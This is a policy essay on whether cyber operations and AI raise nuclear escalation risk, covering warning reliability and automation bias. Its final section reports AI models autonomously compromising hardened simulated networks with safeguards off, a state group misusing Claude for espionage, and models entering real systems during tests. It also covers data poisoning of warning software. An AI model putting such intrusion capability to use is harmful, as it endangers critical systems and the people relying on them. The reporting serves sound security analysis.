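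Parts of this argument apply poorly to nuclear warning. States can get around the preparation problem by breaking into systems long before a crisis, and Borghard and Lonergan accept that they almost certainly do. They argue that an attacker would struggle to keep its access through several rounds of fighting, but an attack on missile warning might need to work only once. Their estimates of preparation time also date from a period when people did nearly all the work. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, observe that AI tools are making the field easier to enter. Faster preparation would shorten the pauses that the restraint argument relies on, though defenders with the same tools could also repair flaws faster.

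### The record of past incidents

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness surveyed cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. In a passage that Borghard and Lonergan quote, they report that rivals tended to respond only to lower-level incidents. The responses were usually tit-for-tat, within one step of the original incident in severity. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Valeriano and Jensen use the record of cyber conflict to argue for a more restrained American policy.

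Borghard and Lonergan know of only two cases in which a state answered hackers with military force. In 2015 the United States used drones against the Islamic State's hackers, and in 2019 Israel bombed a group working for Hamas. Neither target could do much in return, so these cases are weak evidence about conflict between nuclear powers. A more relevant operation took place shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, when US Cyber Command took the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm," offline for a time. No spiral of retaliation followed. Borghard and Lonergan call this initial and limited evidence.

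The record is biased, however. Governments choose their own operations and may have kept them mild because they feared the response to anything worse. Mild responses to many mild attacks therefore do not rule out a violent response to a severe one. The data also leave out operations that nobody discovered or made public.

### Surveys and war games

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described an experiment on public support for retaliation for Good Authority while the Trump administration was preparing its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through an online labor market and had each read about a hypothetical attack on critical American infrastructure. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and the severity of its consequences varied. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents were willing to retaliate with airstrikes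 if it was a cyberattack, compared with 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear.

Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to picture a cyberattack on that scale, or may find it less frightening than an explosion. The gap between cyber and conventional attacks is real but moderate, and 42 percent is a large minority. The scenarios also concerned infrastructure such as water and energy, where victims mostly have to deal with harm already done. A president who has lost missile warning has to worry about what the attacker will do next.

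The Monkey Cage (2018) reported a second survey, with 800 respondents, alongside a set of war games. About 52 percent of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred escalatory offensive options. In the war games, players representing Beijing's leaders also tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

Leal and Musgrave (2023) give some reason to doubt that this restraint would last. In their conjoint experiment, respondents judged hypothetical attacks whose features varied at random. Americans supported retaliation in kind but became willing to escalate as economic damage and casualties rose. This is compatible with Kreps and Schneider's result, which compares attacks that do similar harm. People may respond less forcefully to a cyberattack than to an equally deadly bombing and still want more force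 as the death toll rises. If so, past restraint was due in good part to how little harm the attacks did.

Booth and Reddie designed a war game called Tantalus and ran it 394 times with 1,090 players. Each player chose an action, saw any threats from other players, and could change course before the action took effect. Players were as likely to give up a planned cyber operation under threat as a planned conventional attack. But they made threats much less often over a possible cyber operation than over a possible conventional attack, as if they regarded hacking as inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that cyber operations may be less escalatory than people originally feared, though they acknowledge that real policymakers might not act like players, whose decisions have no real consequences.

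The Council on Foreign Relations described another series of war games in which players held back from using cyber weapons in every game but one. In that game, the leader of the blue team adopted a strategy of "escalate to dominate," using cyberattacks early against domestic and military targets and then launching a large conventional offensive. One unusual leader was enough to break the pattern, which matters a great deal where one person can order a nuclear launch.

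### Jamming and other reversible interference with satellites

Gartzke's reasoning about temporary damage also applies to jamming. A jammer overwhelms a satellite's signal with radio noise, and service returns when the jammer stops. Nobody dies, and the satellite remains intact. A government whose communications satellite is jammed can usually wait or use another channel. Hacking a satellite network can have similarly limited results. Just before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack on the Viasat network cut off customers far beyond Ukraine, but no NATO government responded with force.

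Borghard and Lonergan's points about preparation apply much less to jamming. An army can test, display and reuse a jammer, and the jammer does not depend on a secret software flaw. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, notes that a jammer has to operate openly and within line of sight of its target, which should help the victim identify the attacker. She also considers satellite links easier to attack electronically than radio links between moving platforms, because satellite transmissions come from relatively fixed places. Jamming is therefore easier to use on short notice than hacking, and harder to deny.

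Even a temporary loss of missile warning can be serious. An hour without satellite data would hardly matter in a war that lasts months, but an intercontinental missile reaches its target in less time, and the victim cannot know that the interference will end after an hour. If Gartzke is right that temporary blindness is useful only to someone who plans to exploit it with force, then a government whose warning satellites go blind should expect an attack. In a conventional war, that attack might be a salvo of conventional missiles, but the victim would have to guess whether it was conventional or nuclear.

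None of the surveys or datasets described above covers responses to interference with warning satellites. The case for restraint in space therefore rests on an analogy, which is stronger for communications satellites than for the few satellites that detect launches.

### The missing case

None of the recorded incidents was an attack on a nuclear power's warning or command system during a major war. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* (2022) makes this the main objection to the restraint literature. It defines a militarized crisis as one with high strategic stakes, a heightened chance of war and time pressure. Nuclear-armed peers have never used cyber operations against each other in such a crisis, so past research gives little basis for confidence about one. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* explains why evidence from calmer periods could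 be misleading. If cyber weapons create an incentive to use force, political and strategic considerations may offset it in ordinary times but not in a crisis.

The leading skeptics accept much of this. Borghard and Lonergan warn that a state determined to escalate but lacking a suitable cyber weapon might use conventional force. In a later book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, they describe a narrow set of conditions under which cyber operations could cause inadvertent escalation, and they emphasize threats against nuclear command.

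Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, also find the skeptics generally persuasive but treat nuclear command as a dangerous exception. A state can display its nuclear missiles without making them less effective, and this openness helps opponents judge when to back down. An attacker who has disabled part of an enemy's command system has to keep it secret, or the enemy will repair the damage. In a confrontation, the victim would then keep making threats that it could no longer carry out. The attacker would know this and see no reason to back down, so both sides would expect to prevail.

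Gartzke and Lindsay consider hidden attacks more dangerous than visible ones, because a government that discovers the damage learns that it is weaker than it thought and might compromise. Acton, by contrast, fears what a government would do after finding an intruder in its nuclear networks. No historical case settles the disagreement, and the answer may depend on whether the government thinks it still has time to negotiate.

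Skeptics reply that there are good reasons why nobody has seen such an attack. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, considers covert access to nuclear command extremely difficult, though he also thinks people underrate the risks of trying. Success would bring little benefit unless the attacker was ready to strike, so a state that wants to avoid nuclear war has good reason to leave such systems alone. Gartzke and Lindsay discuss Canopy Wing, an alleged American Cold War program to disrupt Soviet command. They doubt that anyone seriously planned to use it without also attacking Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviets would eventually have recovered and prepared to launch.

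That reply is convincing for systems that serve only nuclear forces. It is weaker for systems that also serve conventional forces, because a state might attack them to win a conventional war, with no interest in their nuclear role. Being hard to hack also protects these shared systems less, since an attacker can jam or bomb a radar or satellite link instead.

### Few hubs or many nodes

Healey and Jervis (2020) proposed that each camp is partly right, because cyber operations can relieve pressure when war is remote but become dangerous when it seems imminent. Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, suggests that the risk of escalation also depends on the structure of the network under attack.

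A network consists of nodes and the paths that connect them. In nuclear command, a node might be a satellite, a radar or a command post. A node with many connections is a hub. Losing one of ten paths between two posts changes little, but losing a hub that every message passes through can stop all communication. Percolation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how networks break up. Its critical threshold is the share of nodes or paths a network can lose before it stops functioning. The threshold is high for a dense network of small nodes and low for one with a few large hubs. States still build networks around hubs because hubs are efficient and make it easier to control who can give orders.

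Schneider combines this with a second distinction, between networks that share components with conventional forces and those that are separate. She assigns an outcome to each combination in a table.

| | Few large hubs, limited paths | Many small nodes, multiple paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
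| **Separate from conventional forces** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

When nuclear systems have few hubs and are separate from conventional ones, an attacker knows exactly what it is hitting and can be fairly sure that the damage will be widespread and lasting. That confidence could tempt it to strike first with nuclear weapons, believing the victim could not retaliate. Schneider puts early American missile warning in this category because it relied on a few satellites that rarely had conventional duties.

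When there are few hubs and conventional and nuclear forces share systems, an attacker may hit a hub to gain an advantage in a conventional war and also cripple the victim's nuclear network. The victim may then escalate under pressure, as Acton argues. In the previous case, an attacker confident of success made the dangerous decision, but here it falls to a victim unsure of what the attack means.

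If a shared network has many small nodes, no single node is worth much as a target, and losing a few is unlikely to cripple nuclear warning. The danger is that the network is so complex that operators may not know how their systems depend on one another, so a minor attack could have effects that surprise both sides and contribute to an accident. A separate network with many nodes avoids most of these problems, but few governments would want to pay for it.

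The table helps explain why the two camps disagree. Many recorded cyberattacks hit civilian networks that had many nodes and recovered. Acton and Talmadge worry about systems such as American warning satellites and China's naval transmitters, which are few and serve both nuclear and conventional forces. These systems belong in the cell where Schneider also expects inadvertent escalation. SIPRI (2026) judges that further entanglement "appears inevitable" after the wars of 2025, which would move more systems into the top row. Separating nuclear from conventional systems would also carry a risk, because an attacker could be more certain of hitting a nuclear target.

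### Sensors, processing hubs and command posts

Schneider considers modern sensor networks resilient. The United States gathers intelligence from many kinds of satellites, aircraft and ground stations, and an attacker would need a different way into each. If one sensor reported false data, analysts could check the data against the other sensors and discard it. Software that combines the data can also keep a usable picture when some sensors fail.

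In a footnote, however, she makes an exception for sensors that are the only source of early warning, such as a limited number that can detect the heat of a launch. Infrared warning satellites closely fit that description, so her optimism applies more to the wider intelligence network than to the satellites that would first report a missile attack. She also notes that buying many sensors from one vendor could give them a common weakness.

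Processing hubs, where data from all these sensors come together, are more exposed. Centralizing the data lets the network survive the loss of a sensor, but it also makes the hub a valuable target in both conventional and nuclear campaigns. If an attack blinded a country's leaders, they might doubt their ability to retaliate. They might then put forces on alert or delegate launch authority in advance, which would make accidents more likely. Schneider thinks a cyberattack could probably shut a hub down only briefly, because such facilities should have generators and manual backups. A short outage would mainly help an attacker who was about to strike.

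Command nodes are the posts from which leaders issue nuclear orders. They are few and have few links, partly by design, because a system that accepted orders from many places would be easier for a rogue officer to misuse. Having so few nodes and links makes command nodes the most dangerous to lose. They are also the hardest to reach, because their communications are encrypted and an attacker would need physical access to cables or a position to intercept radio signals. Schneider expects attacks on them to be the least likely to succeed.

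She considers corrupted data worse than destroyed equipment. When a sensor or link fails, operators know what they have lost and can turn to a backup. False data may go unnoticed, and once operators discover it, they may distrust everything else the system reports. Complex algorithms make this worse because operators cannot easily check how the software reached its result. If forces are already on alert, this confusion could lead to accidental use.

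### Theory and evidence in Schneider's argument

Schneider presents the cells of her table as hypotheses. She does not test them by sorting past attacks by the type of network they hit and comparing the outcomes. Secrecy would make such a test difficult. Most of her technical examples also come from the United States. The network theory is well established, but her example of the internet's resilience concerns the random loss of nodes, whereas attackers choose their targets. A network that tolerates random failures can break up much sooner if an attacker removes its best-connected nodes. This supports her warning about hubs but gives less reason for reassurance about networks that only look decentralized.

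There is better evidence, from the incident data, surveys and war games, that people react cautiously to cyberattacks. Schneider cites a 580-player war game, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), as evidence of the danger of overconfidence. But she also cites the same game, along with Cold War incidents, to show that people have been "overly cautious" about nuclear false alarms. That is in tension with her view that manipulated data could make the chance of accidental use "extraordinarily high." Officers who distrust a warning system can just as well ignore an alarm as act on it.

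American crews readied their bombers in 1961 because the warning lines had gone silent, and again in 1980 because a faulty chip had corrupted NORAD's messages. The 1961 failure occurred at a single relay station, which supports Schneider's point about hubs. A rough comparison of the two incidents does not show that corrupted data are worse than lost data. A skilled attacker would try to make false data more convincing than the chip's errors, though in 1979 officers recognized even the realistic attack on the training tape as false.

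## The case that AI makes missile warning more reliable

Officers recognized the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 as false by checking the data against the sensors. Optimists about AI think software could do this checking continuously, with more sensors than a crew can follow, and give leaders a more accurate warning sooner. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, argue that AI could reduce nuclear risk in this way if militaries let people make the judgments that machines make badly. Better warning might offset some of the danger that Acton and Talmadge describe, because a well-informed government would be less likely to mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one.

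### What better software could do

Missile warning already uses rule-based programs to combine reports from many sensors into one picture, a process called data fusion. SIPRI (2024) calls such programs predictable and transparent, but engineers have to keep updating the rules as conditions change. A machine-learning program instead learns from past data to distinguish a missile launch from sunlight or a faulty detector. It can handle more data, and more kinds of data, but even its designers may be unable to trace how it reached an answer.

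*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists several uses of AI in early warning. AI could improve how systems already compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier missiles. It could assess whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. It could also detect unusual readings that suggest a failing sensor, which would help because equipment faults have caused several false alarms.

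AI might also help after an attack on warning sensors. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, suggests that if an enemy disabled some warning satellites, software could find military, commercial or allied systems to substitute for them and quickly connect those systems to the network. This is the optimists' most direct answer to the entanglement argument, since leaders who still had usable warning data would have less reason to assume the worst. The idea is speculative, because the study relied on existing literature and two expert workshops. A commercial satellite that photographs a place a few times a day also cannot replace one that watches constantly for rocket plumes.

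The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that recognizing a launch faster could also give leaders longer to think. In Blair's timeline the warning teams take about three minutes, so software that did their work instantly could save no more than that, but it would be a large addition to the president's seven. AI might save hours earlier in a crisis. In 1962, at least 36 hours passed between an American aircraft photographing Soviet forces in Cuba and senior officials hearing about it. But McDonnell and colleagues also warn that if the United States, Russia and China all use AI to act faster, their leaders could have less time.

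### From false-track software to a synthesis engine

The Space Force, which runs the American warning satellites, tracks more than 6,500 potential missile events a month. It sees some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which implies about five real events a month. One of its teams proposed using machine learning, based on logs of past operations, to remove many of the false alarms before operators see them.

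Northrop Grumman developed software for the same purpose. In January 2024, C4ISRNET reported that the company expected to deliver it in early 2025 for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of US warning satellites. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use was to begin that year. Neither the company nor the Space Force appears to have published results from operational use. In November 2026, Agahi still wrote of benefits that would come "if successful."

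An 80 percent cut in false alarms would give operators far fewer tracks to examine but still leave about 240 false alarms for each real event. The 80 percent figure also doesn't measure how many real missiles the software would discard, which matters because a filter could remove every false track by rejecting everything.

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) reported that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command continued, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

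Three months later, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that looks for commercial technology, asked companies for a much more ambitious tool, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The call closed on September 24, 2026. The software must combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of missile and space threats. New data must reach the display within five seconds, though DIU would prefer two. The system must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of about five gigabytes a minute. Its results must include confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of data sources. The software must also tell closely spaced objects apart and attribute events to particular attackers or weapons.

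Operators would see the results on displays, and other machines would receive them over a direct link, which DIU wants "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows." The alerts should work whether an analyst makes the decisions, a person only supervises, or the process is fully automated.

DIU does not mention nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the project as an aid to missile defense, where crews must decide within seconds how to use scarce interceptors. A president considering retaliation would gain little from seeing a picture in two seconds instead of five. But missile defense and nuclear warning share some sensors, so the engine could become one of the systems just outside NC3 that worry Shanahan. DIU also sets numerical targets for speed and data volume but none for accuracy, though it counts a record of significant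 improvement over existing systems in a bidder's favor.

### What an alarm would mean

The value of an alarm depends heavily on how rare attacks are. As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in some short period is one in a million. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods without an attack.

In 100 million such periods there would be about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean a real attack only about 1 percent of the time. In general, if *p* is the chance of attack before the alarm (the prior), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

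P(attack, given an alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In a crisis, the prior probability of an attack might be one in 1,000. An alarm from the same sensor would then be correct about 91 percent of the time.

In peacetime, a second, equally accurate sensor whose errors were independent of the first's would confirm 98 of the 99 real detections but only one of the 10,000 false alarms. When both sensors reported an attack, they would be correct about 99 percent of the time. But if the second sensor shared the first one's fault, it would repeat every false alarm and make the warning no more reliable.

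Even a small overlap in the causes of false alarms makes a joint alarm much less reliable. If one false alarm in 100 came from a cause that affects both sensors, the second sensor would confirm about 101 false alarms along with the 98 real attacks, and a joint alarm would be right only about half the time.

| Illustrative case | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| Peacetime, alarm from one sensor | 1% |
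| The same, with 80% fewer false alarms | 5% |
| Peacetime, alarms from two independent sensors | 99% |
| Peacetime, two sensors, one false alarm in 100 has a shared cause | 49% |
| Peacetime, second sensor shares the first one's fault | 1% |
| Crisis, alarm from one sensor | 91% |
| Crisis, one sensor raises an alarm, an independent one detects nothing | 9% |

If the reduction reported for Northrop's software also applied to false reports of an attack, it would raise the single-sensor figure in peacetime from 1 percent to 5 percent. An independent second sensor would raise it far more. The optimists' best argument comes from the last row, where a working radar that detects nothing could turn a probable attack into a probable false alarm during a crisis. Software that kept the radar data flowing could therefore prevent a terrible mistake.

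### Who supplies the political context

Whether a launch is a threat is what SIPRI calls a mystery, and Agahi points out that AI may lack the political and military context to judge it. Petrov relied on such context in 1983. Much of this context enters the calculation through the prior probability.

A confidence score depends on an assumed prior probability of attack, which users may not see. Suppose engineers adjust the software on simulated data in which half the cases are attacks. In that data set, an alarm from the example's sensor would be right 99.99 percent of the time. In peacetime the correct figure would be 1 percent, so displaying the same score would be misleading. DIU requires confidence scores but does not specify which prior to use.

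Depp and Scharre would have software report what it observes and leave the interpretation to people. If it detects a missile being fueled, an alert that reads "fueling" might lead an analyst to look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion. DIU also wants attribution and predictions of how threats will behave. McDonnell and colleagues describe how a leader could misread the software's conclusions. A leader asks whether an enemy nuclear attack is likely, and the software answers yes because it puts the chance just above 50 percent, but the leader may take "likely" to mean a much higher chance.

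People can also misjudge the prior probability of an attack. If leaders believe it is one in 1,000 when it is really one in 10,000, they will judge an alarm 91 percent likely to be real when the correct figure is about 50 percent. China's leaders wrongly expected a Soviet strike in 1969, and their reading of the political situation would have made a false alarm more convincing.

### Training without real attacks

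Developers would have to train warning software on simulated data because there are no real attacks to learn from, and Horowitz thinks this makes hidden flaws more likely. McDonnell and colleagues add that crises and wars are rare and differ from one another, so most of the real data come from peacetime. In their example, AI learns to treat a massive cyberattack as grounds for a nuclear response. But in a war that has already killed thousands of people, a cyberattack might be a step down from bombing, and the software could miss that.

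Optimists can reply that missile launches are common even though nuclear attacks are not. The Space Force's records contain real launches as well as thousands of false tracks, and a rocket engine gives off heat whatever the missile carries. Horowitz also notes that militaries test their systems strictly and have strong reasons to want them to work. DIU requires documentation of the training and test data, and favors bidders who can use synthetic data and validate their models on representative operational cases.

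This reply works better for false alarms than for missed attacks. Engineers can use peacetime records to measure how often the software raises a false alarm in ordinary conditions, but not to establish how well it would detect a large attack with decoys and jamming. If the detection rate in the example were 50 percent instead of 99, an alarm in a crisis would still be right 83 percent of the time. But the system would miss half of all attacks, so the absence of an alarm would offer little reassurance.

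A conventional war could also make false alarms more common by filling the sky with missiles and debris. If the false alarm rate rose tenfold, an alarm in the crisis example would be right about 50 percent of the time instead of 91 percent. Peacetime tests would not reveal this increase. Acton also expects leaders to misread what they see during a conventional war.

### Deceptive inputs and corrupted training data

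SIPRI distinguishes two ways of deceiving a machine-learning system. Data poisoning corrupts the data the system learns from, and input manipulation feeds it misleading data once it is in use. SIPRI considers the available defenses generally inadequate. Making a system harder to deceive often makes it worse at recognizing threats it has not encountered before, which is a serious drawback in missile warning.

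The base-rate calculation offers little protection against deliberate deception, because a measured false-alarm rate covers only accidental errors. An opponent can choose when to act and try to fool both sensors at once. Still, a nuclear-armed state has little to gain from convincing its rival that an attack is coming. It has more reason to hide a real launch, or to make the warning system so erratic that nobody trusts it. Horowitz notes that third parties might also try to deceive a warning system, and some might want to start a war between others.

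Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of a "dual algorithm" rule modeled on dual phenomenology. Two AI systems, built with different algorithms and trained on different data, would assess the same threat. If someone corrupted one system's training data, the two would probably disagree, and operators would know to investigate. But both could reach the same wrong answer if they received the same false sensor reports, so warning would still need two kinds of sensor.

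Older, rule-based software could provide one of the two assessments. It has no training data to poison, and engineers can inspect its logic. Some experts cited by SIPRI expect nuclear states to keep relying on such software because the consequences of failure are so severe.

### Separate sensors, shared software

A satellite and a radar give independent warnings only if nothing that handles their data can corrupt both. A single AI program that fuses their reports could corrupt both. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), imagines an AI that combines all early-warning data to determine whether an attack is under way. He argues that it would "almost certainly" have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains all the sensor data a real attack would produce.

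Whether Lin is right depends on where the AI gets its data. In 1979 the false data entered downstream of the sensors. An AI with direct links to the satellite and radar stations could have noticed, as the officers did, that the sensors had detected nothing, but an AI that received only the contaminated data could not have.

DIU's demand for a record of where data came from could help with this problem, because an operator who saw an alert could check whether any station had sent the reports behind it. But checking takes time, and it works only if the operator can still reach the satellite and radar crews without going through the fusion software.

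Fusion can also hide the loss of a sensor. If software filled the gap left by a failed radar with estimates, the display might look complete although only one kind of sensor was working. In the peacetime example, this could mean treating an alarm as 99 percent certain when the right figure was 1 percent. DIU wants "high-confidence notifications" even when data are degraded. That is dangerous unless the confidence scores fall as the data get worse. McDonnell and colleagues describe a related failure, in which AI wrongly flags a loss of contact with several sensors as a likely attack, much as officers did in 1961.

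### Whether operators would question the machine

All these checks depend on people's willingness to doubt the software. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defense systems shot down two friendly aircraft. Depp and Scharre write that the people supervising the systems did not fully understand the automation and were not effectively in control.

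Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject good advice from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

Kahn and colleagues tested both errors on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, which the experimenters said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some recommendations were deliberately wrong. The study compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries,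 who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed a wrong recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong AI advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases.

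Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and there was nothing to change.

These results give some support to the view that military training can reduce automation bias, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of training. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task from the start, although the statistical model adjusts for both. They were also students who faced no consequences for shooting down the wrong plane. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine raises no alarm. In missile warning, such an error could cause operators to miss an attack.

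The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's larger experiment with 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent. It rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore be worse than none. People were also about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, when they had less time or could see less of the plane.

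Other research suggests that how readily people accept an AI's mistakes depends on their expertise and on the effort needed to correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on data labels with AI suggestions. They corrected the AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Many participants in the other studies were online workers with little reason to check the AI's advice.

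This is encouraging, because warning officers are experts with a very strong reason to be careful. But unlike the experts in these studies, they may spend a whole career without having to recognize a real attack. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Software that removed most false alarms would give crews less practice in spotting them and more reason to believe the next false alarm.

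Horowitz expects users to be overconfident in a new technology at first, then too doubtful, before their trust matches its real performance. Horowitz suggests that a little excess doubt might be a useful hedge against automation bias in missile warning. The illustrative peacetime numbers support this, since a crew that disbelieved every alarm from a single sensor would be right about 99 times in 100, but in the crisis example the same crew would be wrong about nine times in ten.

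## Can AI-assisted intruders disrupt nuclear command and warning?

Even the best warning software depends on the data it receives, which an intruder could block or alter. During 2026, AI has made breaking into ordinary computer networks much faster and cheaper. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it to break into a nuclear command network, where some of the obstacles are physical. The systems around nuclear command are more exposed, including contractors' computers, commercial satellite links and conventional military networks that nuclear forces also use.

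### What AI changes for an attacker

In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The agency found that AI made attackers faster and more persistent and cut their costs, but they were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

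Lower costs matter because attackers can try more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then for *n* attempts:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attempt with a one-in-1,000 chance of success is hardly worth a skilled team's time, but 1,000 independent attempts at those odds have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. This calculation does not hold when attempts fail for a common reason. If a network has no outside connection, remote attempts will fail no matter how often they are repeated. On a closely watched network, each attempt that defenders notice makes the next one harder.

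The strongest public evidence of what AI can do without human help comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design and secure, and its builders left no deliberate way in.

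Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the Zero Energy simulation in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs. The models also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. That ability would matter against nuclear systems, where ready-made hacking tools would often be useless.

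AISI tested the models on a simulated company network, not a nuclear command network. It had switched off their safeguards against misuse, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several other conditions that made the task easier. The table compares the main ones with what is publicly known about nuclear command.

| Condition | Zero Energy | Nuclear command network |
|---|---|---|
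| Way in | The models started with a connection, and a setup error gave them more access than intended | Some systems have no link to the internet |
| Equipment | Windows computers with patches from before September 2026 | Custom machines and military radios, with a growing share of modern computers |
| Defenders | Automated protection, but no person or AI responding to the intrusion | Crews on duty around the clock, who can check with other posts |
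| Goal | Control of the research department's computers | Interference with warning or orders at a useful moment |
| Price of failure | The cost of running the model | Possible discovery, with a risk of escalation |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, was more cautious. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect average score in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, and Irregular concluded that it could endanger real systems. But the model did not successfully attack a fully hardened target, though Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened." Its score for evading detection is more relevant to nuclear command. That score was 52 percent, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent, even though GPT-6 Astra was better at breaking in.

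Models have also had some success against simulated industrial equipment. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No earlier model had solved it.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to try to spy on about thirty organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few key decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and some passwords that Claude reported obtaining did not work. Models have improved greatly since then, but the case does not show that a state can use them to enter a nuclear network.

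AI may also reach systems that nobody meant to attack. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems, mostly by simple means. These incidents give some support to the concern that an autonomous program could spread from a conventional network into a nuclear one, though they do not show that it could cross into an isolated network.

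NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. If so, the reasons Lindsay gives for attackers to leave purely nuclear systems alone still hold, and shared systems remain the more likely targets.

### Isolated networks and custom machines

Some nuclear equipment is so old that an attacker would have trouble connecting to it. Until 2019, a network that carries messages to US nuclear forces stored data on eight-inch floppy disks and used computers designed in the 1970s. Jason Rossi, the Air Force officer whose unit maintained the network, told C4ISRNET, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address identifies a machine on networks such as the internet.

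Isolation makes an attack much harder but not impossible. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz even though the plant's control system had no direct internet connection. Isolated systems still need new software, spare parts and maintenance from outside, so a spy or a compromised supplier might succeed where a remote attacker could not. AI could help such an operation by analyzing stolen designs, but a person would still have to get any equipment into the site.

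Custom-built systems are hard for attackers to practice on. The models in AISI's test could experiment on the target for hours without anyone responding. Someone attacking an unfamiliar military system would need a copy of it or would have to experiment on the real one, where mistakes could reveal the intrusion. Encrypted radio links and guarded cables add obstacles, which is partly why Schneider expects attacks on command posts to succeed least often.

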